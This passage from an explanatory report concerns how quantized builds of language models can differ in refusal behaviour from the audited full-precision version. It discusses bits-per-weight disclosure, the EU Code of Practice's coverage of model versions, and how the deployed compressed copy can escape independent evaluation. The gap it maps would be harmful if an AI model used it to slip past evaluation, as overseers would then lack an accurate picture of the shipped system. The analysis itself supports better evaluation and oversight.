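| Scoring | Judge, missing labels, human labels, and the judge's error rates for each build |
| Results | Refusals lost and gained, shifts, intervals and limits, with the 8-bit control alongside |
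| Examples | Random samples of prompts and replies from each test |
| Problems | Failed and undecided results, attempted repairs, and departures from the plan |
| Gaps | Languages, context lengths and uses that the suite did not cover |

The report should give measured bits per weight because labels are imprecise. Ferrara calculated this figure by dividing the total size of the stored weights by the number of parameters. Qwen3.6-27B came to 2.79 bits and Gemma-4-31B to 2.22, although both files were labeled "2-bit". Ferrara also recorded whether the processor multiplied in 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic for every run, because the weight file doesn't determine this.

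Random samples let readers check the scoring. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025), developers should include at least five samples from each relevant evaluation in their reports to regulators. Public reports may need to leave out dangerous details.

A summary for the invented build could read: "In English, this 4-bit build stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's refusal rate at up to 64K tokens when selected cache layers were kept at 16 bits. It failed at 64K tokens when the whole cache was at 8 bits."

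### Should audits name the precision they tested?

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues for naming the deployed configuration, calling this "a small, cheap, and specific ask". An evaluation is valid only for the version that the evaluator ran, yet a developer may test a model at full precision and ship a compressed copy. Ferrara also wants evaluations to include open-ended writing in several languages.

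The case for naming the configuration is strong, but the changes in refusal that Kaya and Xu and colleagues measured support it better than Ferrara's own results do. In Ferrara's tests, refusal barely changed, and the effect of compression on stereotypes depended on the judge. Ferrara's published measurements also show that the builds used 11% to 40% more bits per weight than their labels suggested, and were 3 to 14 times smaller than the 16-bit original. The article misreports that factor of 3 to 14 as the amount by which labels understate compression.

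A useful disclosure would include the file's hash and main serving settings along with its precision, because two 4-bit files can behave differently and the cache setting can matter as much as the weights. This takes almost no extra work, since the evaluator already has the information.

Testing every build would take far more work. Testing eight quantized versions of one model and the baseline, with 1,600 replies each in the light and heavy cells, requires 14,400 replies. Repeating this for every combination of three runtimes and two cache settings would raise the total to 86,400. Many conversions are made by volunteers who lack the resources for this, and the original developer may not know that a particular conversion exists. It would be more reasonable to expect developers to test the compressed versions they publish and any others that are widely used, and to expect everyone else to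 state plainly that their build is untested.

The EU's Code partly addresses this. Its safety chapter states that one model can have many versions, and its examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones. Developers must describe the versions they make available and how their risks differ. If a deliberate change materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must reassess them before releasing the changed version.

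This language would cover a popular 4-bit version from the original developer, but it is less clear whether it would cover a third party's conversion. The Code also provides for independent evaluators to have access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. For many models, the most capable version would be the full-precision one, so an outside evaluator might never receive the compressed copy that most people use.

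The Code also has limited reach, as the European Commission says that its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce for these models since August 2, 2026. The chapter concerns large-scale risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a 4-bit build that became more likely to help with ordinary fraud might not trigger any of these duties.
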